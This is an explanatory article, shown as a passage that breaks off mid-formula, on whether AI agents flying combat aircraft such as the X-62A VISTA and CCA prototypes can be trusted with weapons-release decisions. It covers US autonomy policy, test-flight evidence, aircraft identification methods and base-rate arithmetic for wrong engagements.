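# Can AI that flies combat aircraft be trusted with the decision to fire, and what test evidence would justify it?

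## What does it mean for software to make the weapons release decision?

The US Air Force tests software that can fly a fighter aircraft in mock combat, and it plans a fleet of uncrewed jets that will use such software in war. Its best-known test aircraft is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. An AI agent (a program that has learned, at least in part, to choose an aircraft's manoeuvres) can fly it with a safety pilot on board. On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat on a flight of about an hour from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Force says that the agents responded to a simulated threat in real time and flew parts of a dogfight, and that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls.

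The Associated Press had a reporter at the flight, and its article ran in the Los Angeles Times as *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024). After climbing out of the cockpit, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. The article also reports his assurance that there will always be human oversight in the system when weapons are used.

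Whether those two statements are consistent depends on what "decide" means, and the agency only paraphrases them. In the caption to its video of the flight, which the broadcaster TEGNA carried, the agency instead writes that Kendall trusts the AI "to fire weapons". That could mean much less than trusting it to decide, since a program can fire a missile without having decided anything.

### One missile shot, step by step

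A fighter can launch a radar-guided missile at an aircraft too far away for a pilot to see. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024), combat beyond visual range has gradually become the main type of air-to-air engagement as weapons and sensors have improved. The engagement sequence for such a shot has seven steps: detect, track, identify, decide, release, guide, and assess.

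The radar sends out pulses, and sensor-processing software separates the faint echo of an aircraft from noise and from echoes off the ground or sea. Tracking software joins successive echoes into one moving object with a position, speed and heading. Identifying the object is harder. The software, or a pilot reading its output, must use whatever evidence is available, including whether the object replies to a coded radio query that friendly military aircraft can answer, what its own radar emissions look like, where it came from, and what other aircraft and ground stations report. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little, because airliners and friendly jets with broken transponders don't reply either.

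The weapons release decision comes next. It is the judgement that a particular object is a lawful and intended target and that a weapon should be fired at it now. This judgement depends on the identification, but also on things the aircraft's sensors don't measure, such as the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when force is permissible) and the commander's aims that day.

Once a person or software has decided to fire, fire-control software calculates whether the missile has enough energy to reach the target at the current range, altitude and closing speed. It then gives the missile the target's predicted position and sends the launch signal. The missile's software steers towards that position, often with radio corrections from the launching aircraft. Near the end of the flight, it switches on a small radar in the nose, called the seeker, and homes in on what the seeker detects.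 The aircraft's sensor software then checks what is still flying, and a person or software decides whether to fire again.

The AI agent chooses the turns, climbs and speeds that bring the aircraft to a place from which its missile would reach the enemy and the enemy's would not reach it. Flight-control software carries out each manoeuvre by adjusting the control surfaces and the engine. In some designs the agent also picks sensor settings, which affect detection. But "AI controlled the aircraft" can be true of a flight in which no software identified anything or decided to fire.

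This seems to have been true of the X-62A. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force experimental test pilot, states that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. By that description, the agent did not have to find its opponent with a radar or work out whose aircraft it was. Kendall saw the manoeuvring from the front seat. The fuller text of the Associated Press report, published by the broadcaster KSL as *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*, describes the X-62A going nearly nose to nose with a second F-16, flown by a human pilot, as each tried to force the other into a vulnerable position. Neither that report nor the Air Force's account describes the software telling a hostile aircraft from a friendly one.

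### How an agent learns to fly a fight

A common way to build such an agent is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward, nearly always in a simulator. The program acts, the simulator returns a number (the reward) for how well things went, and over very many rounds the program shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. It ends up with a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. In symbols, training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

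r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for somewhat less than early ones.

In *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) describe an agent that flies a simulated fighter in missile combat and learns from rewards based on operational measures of performance. They also plan to have it fight copies of itself, hoping it will develop new tactics. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry in a simulated dogfighting tournament run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That agent had several policies, each specialized in one aspect of a fight, and another layer of learned software that chose among them during the fight. The X-62A's operators told the Associated Press that its software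 first learns in a simulator from millions of data points, then tests its conclusions in the air. The flight data goes back into the simulator for more learning.

Designers define success for the software through the reward. A program rewarded for getting behind an opponent learns to do that. If the other aircraft in its simulator is always the enemy, the program cannot learn there to tell whether it should shoot an aircraft. According to the Air Force's account, Kendall described AI as the automation of decisions that people used to make, and added that "it's very specific". That seems right, and it is a reason to ask which decisions the software had practised.

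### Recommending, carrying out, deciding

Software can play three different roles in firing a missile, and news reports often confuse them. It can recommend a shot by marking an object as probably hostile, and perhaps ranking it above others, while a person makes the choice. It can carry out a shot that a person has ordered by flying the aircraft into range, waiting until the missile can reach the target, and launching. Or it can decide for itself that an object is a target and that the missile should be fired.

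Software that only recommends targets is in effect deciding on them if no person reviews its recommendations before an attack. In a September 2026 article on United Nations talks about autonomous weapons, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo cites a Washington Post report on the US war with Iran. According to the Post, US forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about forty an hour. People may well have chosen every one of those targets, but how much their judgment added depends on how many people there were and how long they spent on each target, and the article gives neither figure. Segye Ilbo also reports, citing the Post and its anonymous sources, that a clause requiring human review of AI-selected targets before an attack was dropped from the UN draft.

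When a person orders a shot and software carries it out, the shot can still go wrong. If two aircraft cross paths, the tracking software may confuse them and send the missile at the one nobody chose. Even then, the person who gave the order decided which aircraft was a target.

The US military says that it has not gone further than this. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine from that April. The new text contrasts present systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Outsiders have little means of checking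 the claim that no American system yet makes that decision, since the revised doctrine is not public.

### Where US policy draws the line

The governing text, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

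A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive gives the fire-and-forget missile as an example, including the type whose seeker finds the target only after launch. Such a missile homes on what it finds in its "acquisition basket", the region that the seeker can search when it switches on. The directive still classes it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the probability that only the chosen targets are in the basket. So even a weapon in this old and familiar category may hit something the operator did not choose.

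An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive includes the *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* as one type, in which a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. An example would be a radar-directed gun on a warship that selects and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The directive describes local defence of this kind against sudden or massed attacks, though it names no system.

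Russia's V2U drone is the closest example in recent writing to an autonomous weapon without a supervisor. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call it fully autonomous. They also write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that takes a goal and then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. These statements seem to conflict, but a weapon needs much less than end-to-end autonomy to count as autonomous under the directive. A drone that flew a fixed route and then picked its own target at the end would qualify.

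The same uncrewed fighter, with the same agent and missile, can be a semi-autonomous weapon under one order and an autonomous weapon under another. If a commander orders it to attack a particular flight of four enemy aircraft, it is semi-autonomous, because the directive gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group. If the commander orders it to attack any fighter of a certain model inside a patrol area, it is autonomous, because a model of aircraft does not count as a specific target group and the software therefore chooses the target.

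US policy also allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, and control the "timing of when to fire". The release decision covers both what to fire at and when, and the policy lets software decide when to fire as long as a person selects the target.

Kendall's two statements can therefore be reconciled in at least two ways. He may have meant that software could time the shot at an aircraft that a person had selected. Or he may have meant that software could also choose the aircraft, while a person watched and could call off the shot. The second arrangement includes human oversight, but it is still an autonomous weapon system by his own department's definition. To justify letting software time a shot, tests have to show that it launches at the right moment and at the object the person selected.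 Letting it choose the aircraft requires evidence for the far larger claim that it picks the right objects out of everything that might be in the sky.

The directive's definition has changed slightly over time and may change again. The first edition, of 2012, referred to intervention by "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded in *Weapons autonomy*; the 2023 edition has only "an operator". The change seems to make little difference, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person. More seriously, Bondar and Mande argue that readers apply the definition to the drone or the missile, while command software that fuses sensor reports and assigns targets to weapons increasingly does the selecting. They want the directive to cover that software by name. Even if the existing definition arguably covers any chain in which no person selects the target, wherever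 the software sits, the directive exempts autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems", and a targeting network might qualify for that exemption. This is a practical worry for uncrewed jets that receive their targets over a data link.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by early September. Segye Ilbo reported that the new text was not public as of late September, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

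### The vocabulary of testing

A *wrong engagement* is the release of a weapon at something the commander did not intend, or was not permitted, to attack. The directive's term, "unintended engagement", is similar but also covers unacceptable collateral damage. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and its glossary adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. A system that never fired would make no wrong engagements but would be useless, so any test has to count failures to fire when the system should have, as well as wrong engagements.

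Engineers distinguish two ways of checking a system. *Verification* shows that it meets its written specification. For example, if the specification requires two independent signs of hostility before the software labels an aircraft an enemy, verification shows that the software never does so with fewer. *Validation* shows that the system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Two signs may be too few over a crowded strait where airliners cross the patrol area and the enemy imitates friendly signals, so software that passed verification could still shoot at the wrong aircraft.

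Both kinds of check hold only for stated *operating conditions*, meaning the places, targets, weather, sensors and threats for which someone has approved the system. The White House memorandum calls a system reliable if it performs as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robust if it keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If an agent won every dogfight over the California desert against one known opponent, that would be some evidence of its reliability there, but it would not show how robust the agent is over a contested sea, with unfamiliar aircraft nearby and an enemy jamming its radar.

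## What have the test flights and missile firings shown so far?

AI agents have flown the X-62A in mock combat since December 2022, at first against simulated opponents and later against a crewed F-16. In 2026 an agent on the same aircraft locked a heat sensor onto another jet without human help, and two uncrewed American jets fired missiles over the Mojave Desert. The software's role differed greatly between these trials, so it matters who or what chose the target in each and who gave the order to fire.

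### From the simulator to a dogfight with a crewed F-16

DARPA started in simulation, with the AlphaDogfight tournament of 2020. Combat is easier for an agent in a simulator, in ways that matter for the decision to fire. The simulator already tracks the opponent's exact position, so designers can give it to the agent, which then never has to find the opponent. The only consequence of a collision for the agent is whatever penalty its designers wrote into the reward, so it may learn head-on attacks that a human pilot would refuse to fly. Winning there shows little beyond skill at manoeuvring under the simulator's rules.

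Flights on a real fighter, the X-62A, followed at Edwards between 1 and 16 December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that two programmes shared 12 test flights. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated adversary one-on-one beyond visual range. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew dogfights against simulated aircraft controlled by other AI software.

The agents flew a real aircraft against an enemy that existed only as data supplied by the test teams. Because the fight was one-on-one, that enemy was the only possible target. The laboratory does not mention simulated missile launches. If the agents made any, the launches could have tested their timing but not their choice of target.

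The flights tested whether manoeuvres learned in a simulator still work on a real aircraft. According to the laboratory, the agents manoeuvred tactically while staying inside real airspace boundaries. Engineers could switch from one programme's software to the other's in minutes, and in several cases pilots completed tests for both within hours. An official from the laboratory's programme said the X-62A's "safety trip system" let the team change an agent after a flight and fly the new version the same day without airworthiness problems.

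Less than a year after engineers installed the first AI agents, the X-62A was dogfighting against a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). If that was their closing speed, they were a little over a second from a collision. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI with a switch, but they never had to during the dogfights.

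That is good evidence that an agent can fly close to another aircraft without endangering it, at least under test rules and with a pilot ready to take over. It is weaker evidence about how well the agents fought, because Kohler gives neither a score nor the number of engagements. He writes that the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. Because the engineers kept rewriting the program, a clean record for an early version is only limited evidence about a later one.

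Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said dogfighting was a problem to solve so that the team could start testing AI in the air, not the goal itself. He said every lesson applies to any task one could give an autonomous system. The methods do seem to apply that widely, such as building up from defence to attack and keeping an independent off switch, but that doesn't mean the results carry over to other tasks.

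Kohler, chief spokesman for the test wing at Edwards, later said that human operators had locked onto the targets in these fights while the AI flew the plane. Kendall's flight in May 2024 was part of the same stage of the work.

### Dodging a missile, then finding a target

Lockheed Martin announced the next X-62A trial, HAVE REMY, in February 2026. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School chose the task, which was to evade a surface-to-air missile. Martin Chomsky writes in *Lockheed Martin Skunk Works tests tactical AI on X-62A VISTA* that the students shaped the agents' training within hours, using billions of simulated missions, and then flew the agents across more than 100 test points. A test point is one planned manoeuvre or condition, and a single flight can cover many.

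Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* describes a test in which an AI agent received a cue that a simulated missile had been launched. The agent then took control of the aircraft, chose a defensive response and flew it while the pilot kept his hands off the stick and the safety crew stood ready to intervene.

Lockheed says the skill transferred consistently from the simulator to the aircraft. Neither account includes how many of the simulated missiles would have missed, so outsiders can't tell how good the evasion was. The agent also had no target to choose and no weapon to fire. Dodging a missile that isn't there wastes some speed and height, which is a less serious mistake than firing at an enemy that isn't there, since that could kill somebody.

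HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, went further into the engagement sequence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports Lockheed's count of 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet over eight test flights. The X-62A carried an infrared search and track pod, which detects an aircraft's heat without emitting a signal. The agent interpreted the live sensor data and steered the X-62A to the intercept.

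Kohler told the magazine that this time the AI locked onto the targets itself. A lock means that the sensor keeps following one object. HAVE HEAT was an advance because the X-62A's agents had earlier flown without real-world sensors. Software now detected and tracked targets as well as flying the aircraft, using noisy data from a physical sensor.

The agent still did not have to identify anything, according to the public accounts. An infrared pod can show that something warm is at a certain bearing, but that is weak evidence of whose aircraft it is. The T-38 was a partner in the test, and in the magazine's report neither the Air Force nor Lockheed mentions other aircraft that the agent had to notice and leave alone. Ron Fehlen, a Lockheed vice president, said that the AI could "close the sensor-to-action loop". That is fair, but the action was a manoeuvre, and nobody describes even a simulated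 shot.

Lockheed reports 27 completed intercepts but does not say how many the agent attempted. Even if the agent succeeded in all 27 of 27 attempts, its true failure rate could still be fairly high.

The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with RTX's PhantomStrike radar. Kohler expects the team to finish installing it by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027. Because a radar measures range and speed directly, sensing in these tests would be more like sensing in a real long-range engagement. Kohler did not say whether the testers will also require the agent to tell one aircraft from another.

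### Orders from another cockpit

The Air Force intends its CCA to take direction from a pilot in a crewed fighter. General Atomics rehearsed this at its own expense on 17 October 2025, when an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*). In the summer of 2026, real CCA prototypes flew next to crewed fighters, but the fighters did not control them on those flights (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

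That changed in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot sent what the Air Force calls high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A, the CCA prototype built by Anduril. The trade site ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot did not fly the drone directly. The drone's software interpreted the orders and turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

How much the demonstration left to the software depends on the wording of the orders, and neither account quotes any. An order to attack one particular aircraft and an order to keep enemy fighters out of an area could both be called high-level directives, but only the second leaves the choice of target to the drone. It is also unclear whether the simulated tasks included a shot. The demonstration shows that a pilot who is busy flying can pass orders to one drone and have its software carry them out, but not whether the software chose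 any targets.

### Live missiles

Turkey and Australia fired missiles from aircraft of this kind before the United States did. In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) writes that a Turkish Kizilelma drone launched two Gökdoğan air-to-air missiles in December 2025, one of them at a physical target drone. Later that month, the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing fired an AIM-120, the standard American radar-guided air-to-air missile, from an MQ-28 Ghost Bat and successfully engaged a jet-powered target drone. Trevithick does not report who picked the target or gave the order to fire in either case.

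The American shots are better documented on that point. On 15 July 2026 the US Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 at a digital target, a simulated aircraft that existed only as data. According to Mark Shushnar, a vice president at Anduril, the drone took off from Edwards and the company's Lattice software took in a target track. He said an operator then told the aircraft to engage that target, and it fired "as instructed".

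So the track came from outside, a person gave the order, and software carried it out. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* gives a more dramatic version, in which the onboard software found the target and locked on before a human on the ground gave the command to fire. Both versions include the human order, but Shushnar's account of the search is more credible because he works for the company that built the software and would have had every reason to mention it if the software had found the target by itself.

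Although the test was described as "live-fire", an Air Force spokesperson called the missile inert (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*). Presumably that means it had no explosive warhead, since it left the aircraft under its own power.

The Air Force worked up to the shot in stages. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the YFQ-44A first carried inert missiles so engineers could measure how it handled with the extra load. The team then checked the data link between aircraft and weapon in simulation, to make sure the aircraft executed an operator's commands precisely. The launch followed, but like the earlier stages it tested only whether the aircraft followed orders, not its judgement.

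In the same announcement, the Air Force makes its plainest public commitment on the subject: "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." It says the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. The announcement also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying the tests validate that CCA "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

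These two statements are compatible as long as the pilot's parameters specify the target and the software handles only the flying and the launch. White did not say how wide the parameters may be. The July test used narrow ones, a single track and a single order. The commitment is a policy that a later Secretary could change, and it doesn't establish what the software can or can't do.

The other CCA prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 in November 2026. Stassis (2026) reported the shot on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. The target was again digital and over the Mojave Desert, but this missile came from an internal weapons bay, whereas the YFQ-44A carries its missiles under the wings. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) focuses on the bay's advantages for stealth and aerodynamics and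 does not mention who ordered the launch. The Air Force's July commitment covers every CCA, so a person presumably gave the order. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* describes earlier flights that checked how precisely the aircraft carried out operator commands, the same preparation the YFQ-44A had.

The aircraft that go to war may run different software from the one that fired in July, which further limits what that firing can prove about them. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force reaches CCA milestone with live-firing of missile*, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are still competing to supply the mission software for this first batch of CCA, and the Air Force expects to choose a primary provider in 2027. If Anduril loses, the July firing will still be evidence about the airframe, the missile rail and the radio link, but much weaker evidence about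 the software that receives a pilot's order.

### What a digital target can test

A digital target is a position, speed and heading that a computer generates and sends to the aircraft's software, with no real object at that position in the sky. It is fairly easy to work out from the engagement sequence which steps a shot at a digital target exercises.

A target written into the test leaves detection untested, because no sensor has to find it. Most of the tracking is untested too, since in July the Lattice software received a track that was already complete. The test also does not test identification, because whoever wrote in the target had already decided that it was hostile.

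Release is the fully realistic part of the test. The order must reach the aircraft over the link, and the aircraft must pass the right data to the missile. The missile must then separate cleanly and light its motor without damaging the aircraft, and if it is launched from an internal bay, it must also clear the doors. Simulations of these events can be wrong, and a mistake could destroy the aircraft, so it makes sense to try them first with no warhead and nobody in the way.

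Firing at an imaginary aircraft tests only part of the missile's guidance. The missile can fly towards the aircraft's supposed position, and engineers can compare its path with the one they predicted. But its seeker has nothing to find at the end unless someone feeds it artificial echoes, and no account of either American shot mentions that. Without a real target, engineers can only calculate whether the missile would have hit.

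First shots from crewed fighters have sometimes been just as limited. When an F-35A first launched an AIM-120 in 2013, Wings Magazine (2013) reported that the aircraft and missile could communicate until ejection and that the missile's motor had fired. Launches at targets were to follow later that year. King, in *Eagle II fires first missile during live-fire event*, describes a more demanding test, in which an F-15EX detected a target drone with its own sensors, built a track good enough for a weapon, and launched. A two-person crew could do that in a test because the Air Force already had some grounds to believe that its aircrew know whom to shoot. Grounds for believing the same of software would have to come from another source.

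The Kizilelma and the MQ-28 fired at real drones, so their missiles had something to home in on, unlike those in the American firings. But a physical target doesn't fix the problem. The drone is there to be shot at and range staff keep other aircraft away, so a weapon that attacked the first thing it detected would do well in such a test.

With digital targets, testers could fill the simulated sky with airliners, friendly fighters and enemy aircraft that the rules forbid attacking, and see which ones the software picks, without risk to anyone. That would test the logic of its choices on clean data, but not on the messier data that real sensors produce. Still, a program that chose badly on clean data should not be trusted with a missile. No public account of the two American firings mentions any such extra aircraft.

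### What each trial tested

The table compares the trials on the steps that matter for trust. "None reported" means that public accounts describe no test of software performing that step, though there may have been secret tests.

| Trial | Manoeuvre | Sensing | Identification | Release mechanics | Software's decision to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | In simulation only | No | None reported | No | None reported |
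| X-62A, December 2022 | Yes, against simulated opponents | No | None reported | No | None reported |
| X-62A against a crewed F-16 | Yes | No, humans made the lock | None reported | No | None reported |
| HAVE REMY, announced February 2026 | Yes, evasion | No, the missile was simulated | None reported | No | None reported |
| HAVE HEAT, 2026 | Yes | Yes, infrared | None reported | No | None reported |
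| F-22 directing a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Yes | Not described | None reported | No | None reported |
| Kizilelma firing, December 2025 | Not described | Partly, one target was physical | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| MQ-28 firing, December 2025 | Not described | Partly, the target was physical | None reported | Yes | None reported |
| YFQ-44A firing, July 2026 | Little described | No, the track came from outside | None reported | Yes | No, an operator gave the order |
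| YFQ-42A firing, November 2026 | Not described | No, the target was digital | None reported | Yes | No, by Air Force policy |

The table has no entries for the decision to fire or for identification, on which that decision depends. The manoeuvre column is the fullest, and HAVE HEAT has made a start on sensing. No row combines an agent that finds its own target with a real missile launch. The capabilities for sensing, manoeuvre and release may well now exist separately and need only ordinary engineering to join them, but joining them would still not produce a single case in which software looked at several aircraft and correctly held fire on some of them.

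US policy explains the lack of test results for the American aircraft. If a human always makes the decision to fire, the Air Force does not need to know how well software would make it, and a programme trying to field jets before the end of the decade has good reasons to use its flights for other things. The lack of results therefore does not suggest that software tried to tell targets from bystanders and failed. But if Kendall meant in 2024 that software could choose whom to shoot, no published trial supported his confidence, and none announced since then has supported it either.

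## Why does flying well not show that software can be trusted to fire?

According to the Los Angeles Times, Kendall based his trust on what he saw during his flight. He may have had other grounds, such as secret tests, but on the public record he inferred that software which flies and fights well can also decide when to fire. That inference needs all of these premises:

1. The software flies a real fighter well and does well in mock combat.
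2. Firing is the same kind of decision as a manoeuvre, so a good record at one is evidence about the other.
3. The mock combat tested whether the software could work out whom to fight.
4. Training rewarded the software for holding fire when it should.
5. Skill shown in tests will carry over to conditions the software hasn't met.

The claim about flying has good support, but the remaining premises are much weaker. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a briefing by the Air Force colonel who then directed operational testing of the F-35, reports that the winning AlphaDogfight agent beat a graduate of an advanced weapons course 5–0. Javorsek credits the agent's "superior aiming and decision making", but those decisions were about how to beat the only other aircraft in the simulator.

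### Room to recover

A flying mistake usually shows up at once. If an agent lets the nose drop too far, the next instrument reading shows it, and the agent can correct it a moment later. The X-62A also has "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to the trade publication The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, they disengage the experimental software, steady the aircraft and hand control to the safety pilot. Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", yet he said every test had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. If unproven software can fly safely with these protections, safe flights are only limited evidence about the software itself.

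A mistaken missile launch leaves much less room to recover. A crew might in principle steer the missile away while it still accepts radio corrections, but only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The missile's flight would not reveal the mistake, because it flies just as well towards an airliner as towards a bomber.

Good flying and shooting can make a mistaken decision to fire deadlier. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, found that mechanical malfunction alone causes very few incidents. In almost all incidents, someone deliberately attacks the wrong target, and modern weapons nearly always go where people aim them.

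In the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to US Central Command (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). All six crew members survived. *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National News) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets. If that is right, the pilot shot accurately but mistook allied aircraft for enemies.

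Americans may have made the same mistake. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with an initial review believe an American fighter shot down a US F-16 near Oman on 4 December 2026. Central Command was still investigating.

Cases like these are also an argument for trying software. The Office of Technology Assessment describes how air-defence gunners in exercises become much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile after an attack by "hostile" aircraft. A program has no fear of dying, so it might judge the next aircraft more evenly. But testers would have to measure how well it identifies aircraft, which a dogfight score doesn't show.

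### How a fighter finds out whose aircraft it is

In the published dogfights, the opponent's identity was known before take-off, but in war a pilot has to work it out from several kinds of evidence, any of which can be wrong.

The most direct way to identify a friendly aircraft is a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The shooter's equipment sends the query in the direction of the radar beam, and encryption makes it hard for an enemy to fake the query or a friendly transponder's reply.

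A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. It may be an airliner or have a broken transponder, but it may also belong to an ally that lacks compatible equipment or the current encryption keys, or a friendly pilot may have switched the transponder off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they turned theirs off when they entered enemy airspace, because they feared a query would trigger a reply that gave them away. Jamming can also block the exchange. So the system sorts aircraft into friends and unknowns, and other methods have to find the enemies among the unknowns.

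The newer American standard, Mode 5, reduces one of these problems. Before firing, a pilot can send a "lethal interrogation", a last query that friendly aircraft answer even when keeping radio silence. Breaking Defense's *Just like Top Gun* (2020) calls this one of the biggest improvements, though the article reads like publicity for Raytheon, which makes the equipment. The query can't identify a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says Mode 5 identifies friendly platforms that carry a transponder, and expects other techniques to help identify enemies and neutrals. Joe Beissner, a former F-15E flyer who works for Raytheon, told Breaking Defense that a crew needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before it can engage.

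Radar can supply some of that positive evidence. The spinning blades in a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the radar echo, in a pattern that depends on the engine. But this identifies only the engine, and only when the radar has a suitable view of it. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that some F-16s have one manufacturer's engine and some another's, while the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one. A radar with very short pulses can pick out separate reflecting surfaces along an aircraft's body, but to identify the aircraft from them, the software needs a catalogue of how each type looks to radar from every angle and with different weapons attached.

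An infrared sensor may show a shape at close enough range, but rain that radar can penetrate may block its view. A receiver can also recognise an enemy radar by its characteristic pulses, if the radar is on.

Even knowing an aircraft's type for certain may not be enough to tell which side it belongs to. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France, which was fighting on the American side.

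An aircraft's flight behaviour can help identify it as hostile. If a surveillance aircraft tracks a jet continuously from takeoff at an enemy airfield, few people would doubt that the jet is hostile. But the track may break when the jet passes behind a mountain or close to another aircraft. Pilots also tend to treat any aircraft flying with a known enemy as hostile. This is usually right, but it is wrong when the aircraft is a friendly fighter chasing the enemy.

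Much of this evidence comes from other aircraft and ground stations, which can detect things the shooter can't. But their reports may arrive late when the network is busy, and the shooter may have no way to check them.

Rules of engagement specify what to do when the evidence is incomplete, including whether to presume that an unknown aircraft is friendly or hostile. Either presumption can be wrong, and a rule written for one situation can be dangerous in another.

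### When most contacts are not hostile

Even software that looks accurate can make many wrong engagements if few of the aircraft it sees are hostile. In an invented example, software examines 1,000 aircraft, of which 50 are hostile. It correctly flags 95% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so one in six of the aircraft it flags is not hostile.

Of 50 hostile aircraft, the software flags 47.5 on average and misses 2.5. It also flags 1% of the 950 non-hostile aircraft, or 9.5. If it fires at everything it flags, 9.5 of its 57 shots, or one in six, are wrong, even though it clears 99% of the non-hostile aircraft.

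The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the software classifies a contact, the odds that it is hostile are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The software flags 95% of hostile contacts and 1% of others, so a flag is 95 times as likely for a hostile contact. Multiplying the original odds by 95 gives odds of 95 to 19, or 5 to 1, that a flagged contact is hostile.

Now suppose a commander will accept one wrong shot in 1,000. If the software still catches 95% of the enemies, its false-alarm rate, *f*, has to satisfy

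950*f* / (950*f* + 47.5) = 1/1,000

so *f* is about 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The rate has to fall from 1% by a factor of about 200. A test in which the only other aircraft is the enemy can't measure this rate at all, because it contains nothing for the software to flag wrongly.

Requiring a second piece of evidence helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first. If two checks of the same quality must both flag a contact, the odds that a flagged contact is an enemy rise to 475 to 1, though missed enemies nearly double, from 2.5 to about 4.9. But the errors often won't be independent. A friendly pilot who keeps radio silence may withhold both the IFF reply and the radar emissions that would have shown whose side the aircraft was on, so both checks can fail together.

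The assumption that few contacts are hostile is realistic for some wars. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that in conflicts where the United States had overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft would probably be friendly. It concluded that an aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query would probably not justify firing on it.

### A wrong shot and a missed one

How sure the shooter should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a contact is hostile, *W* the harm done by shooting at something that isn't, and *M* the harm done by leaving an enemy alone. Counting only these harms, firing makes sense when

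*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

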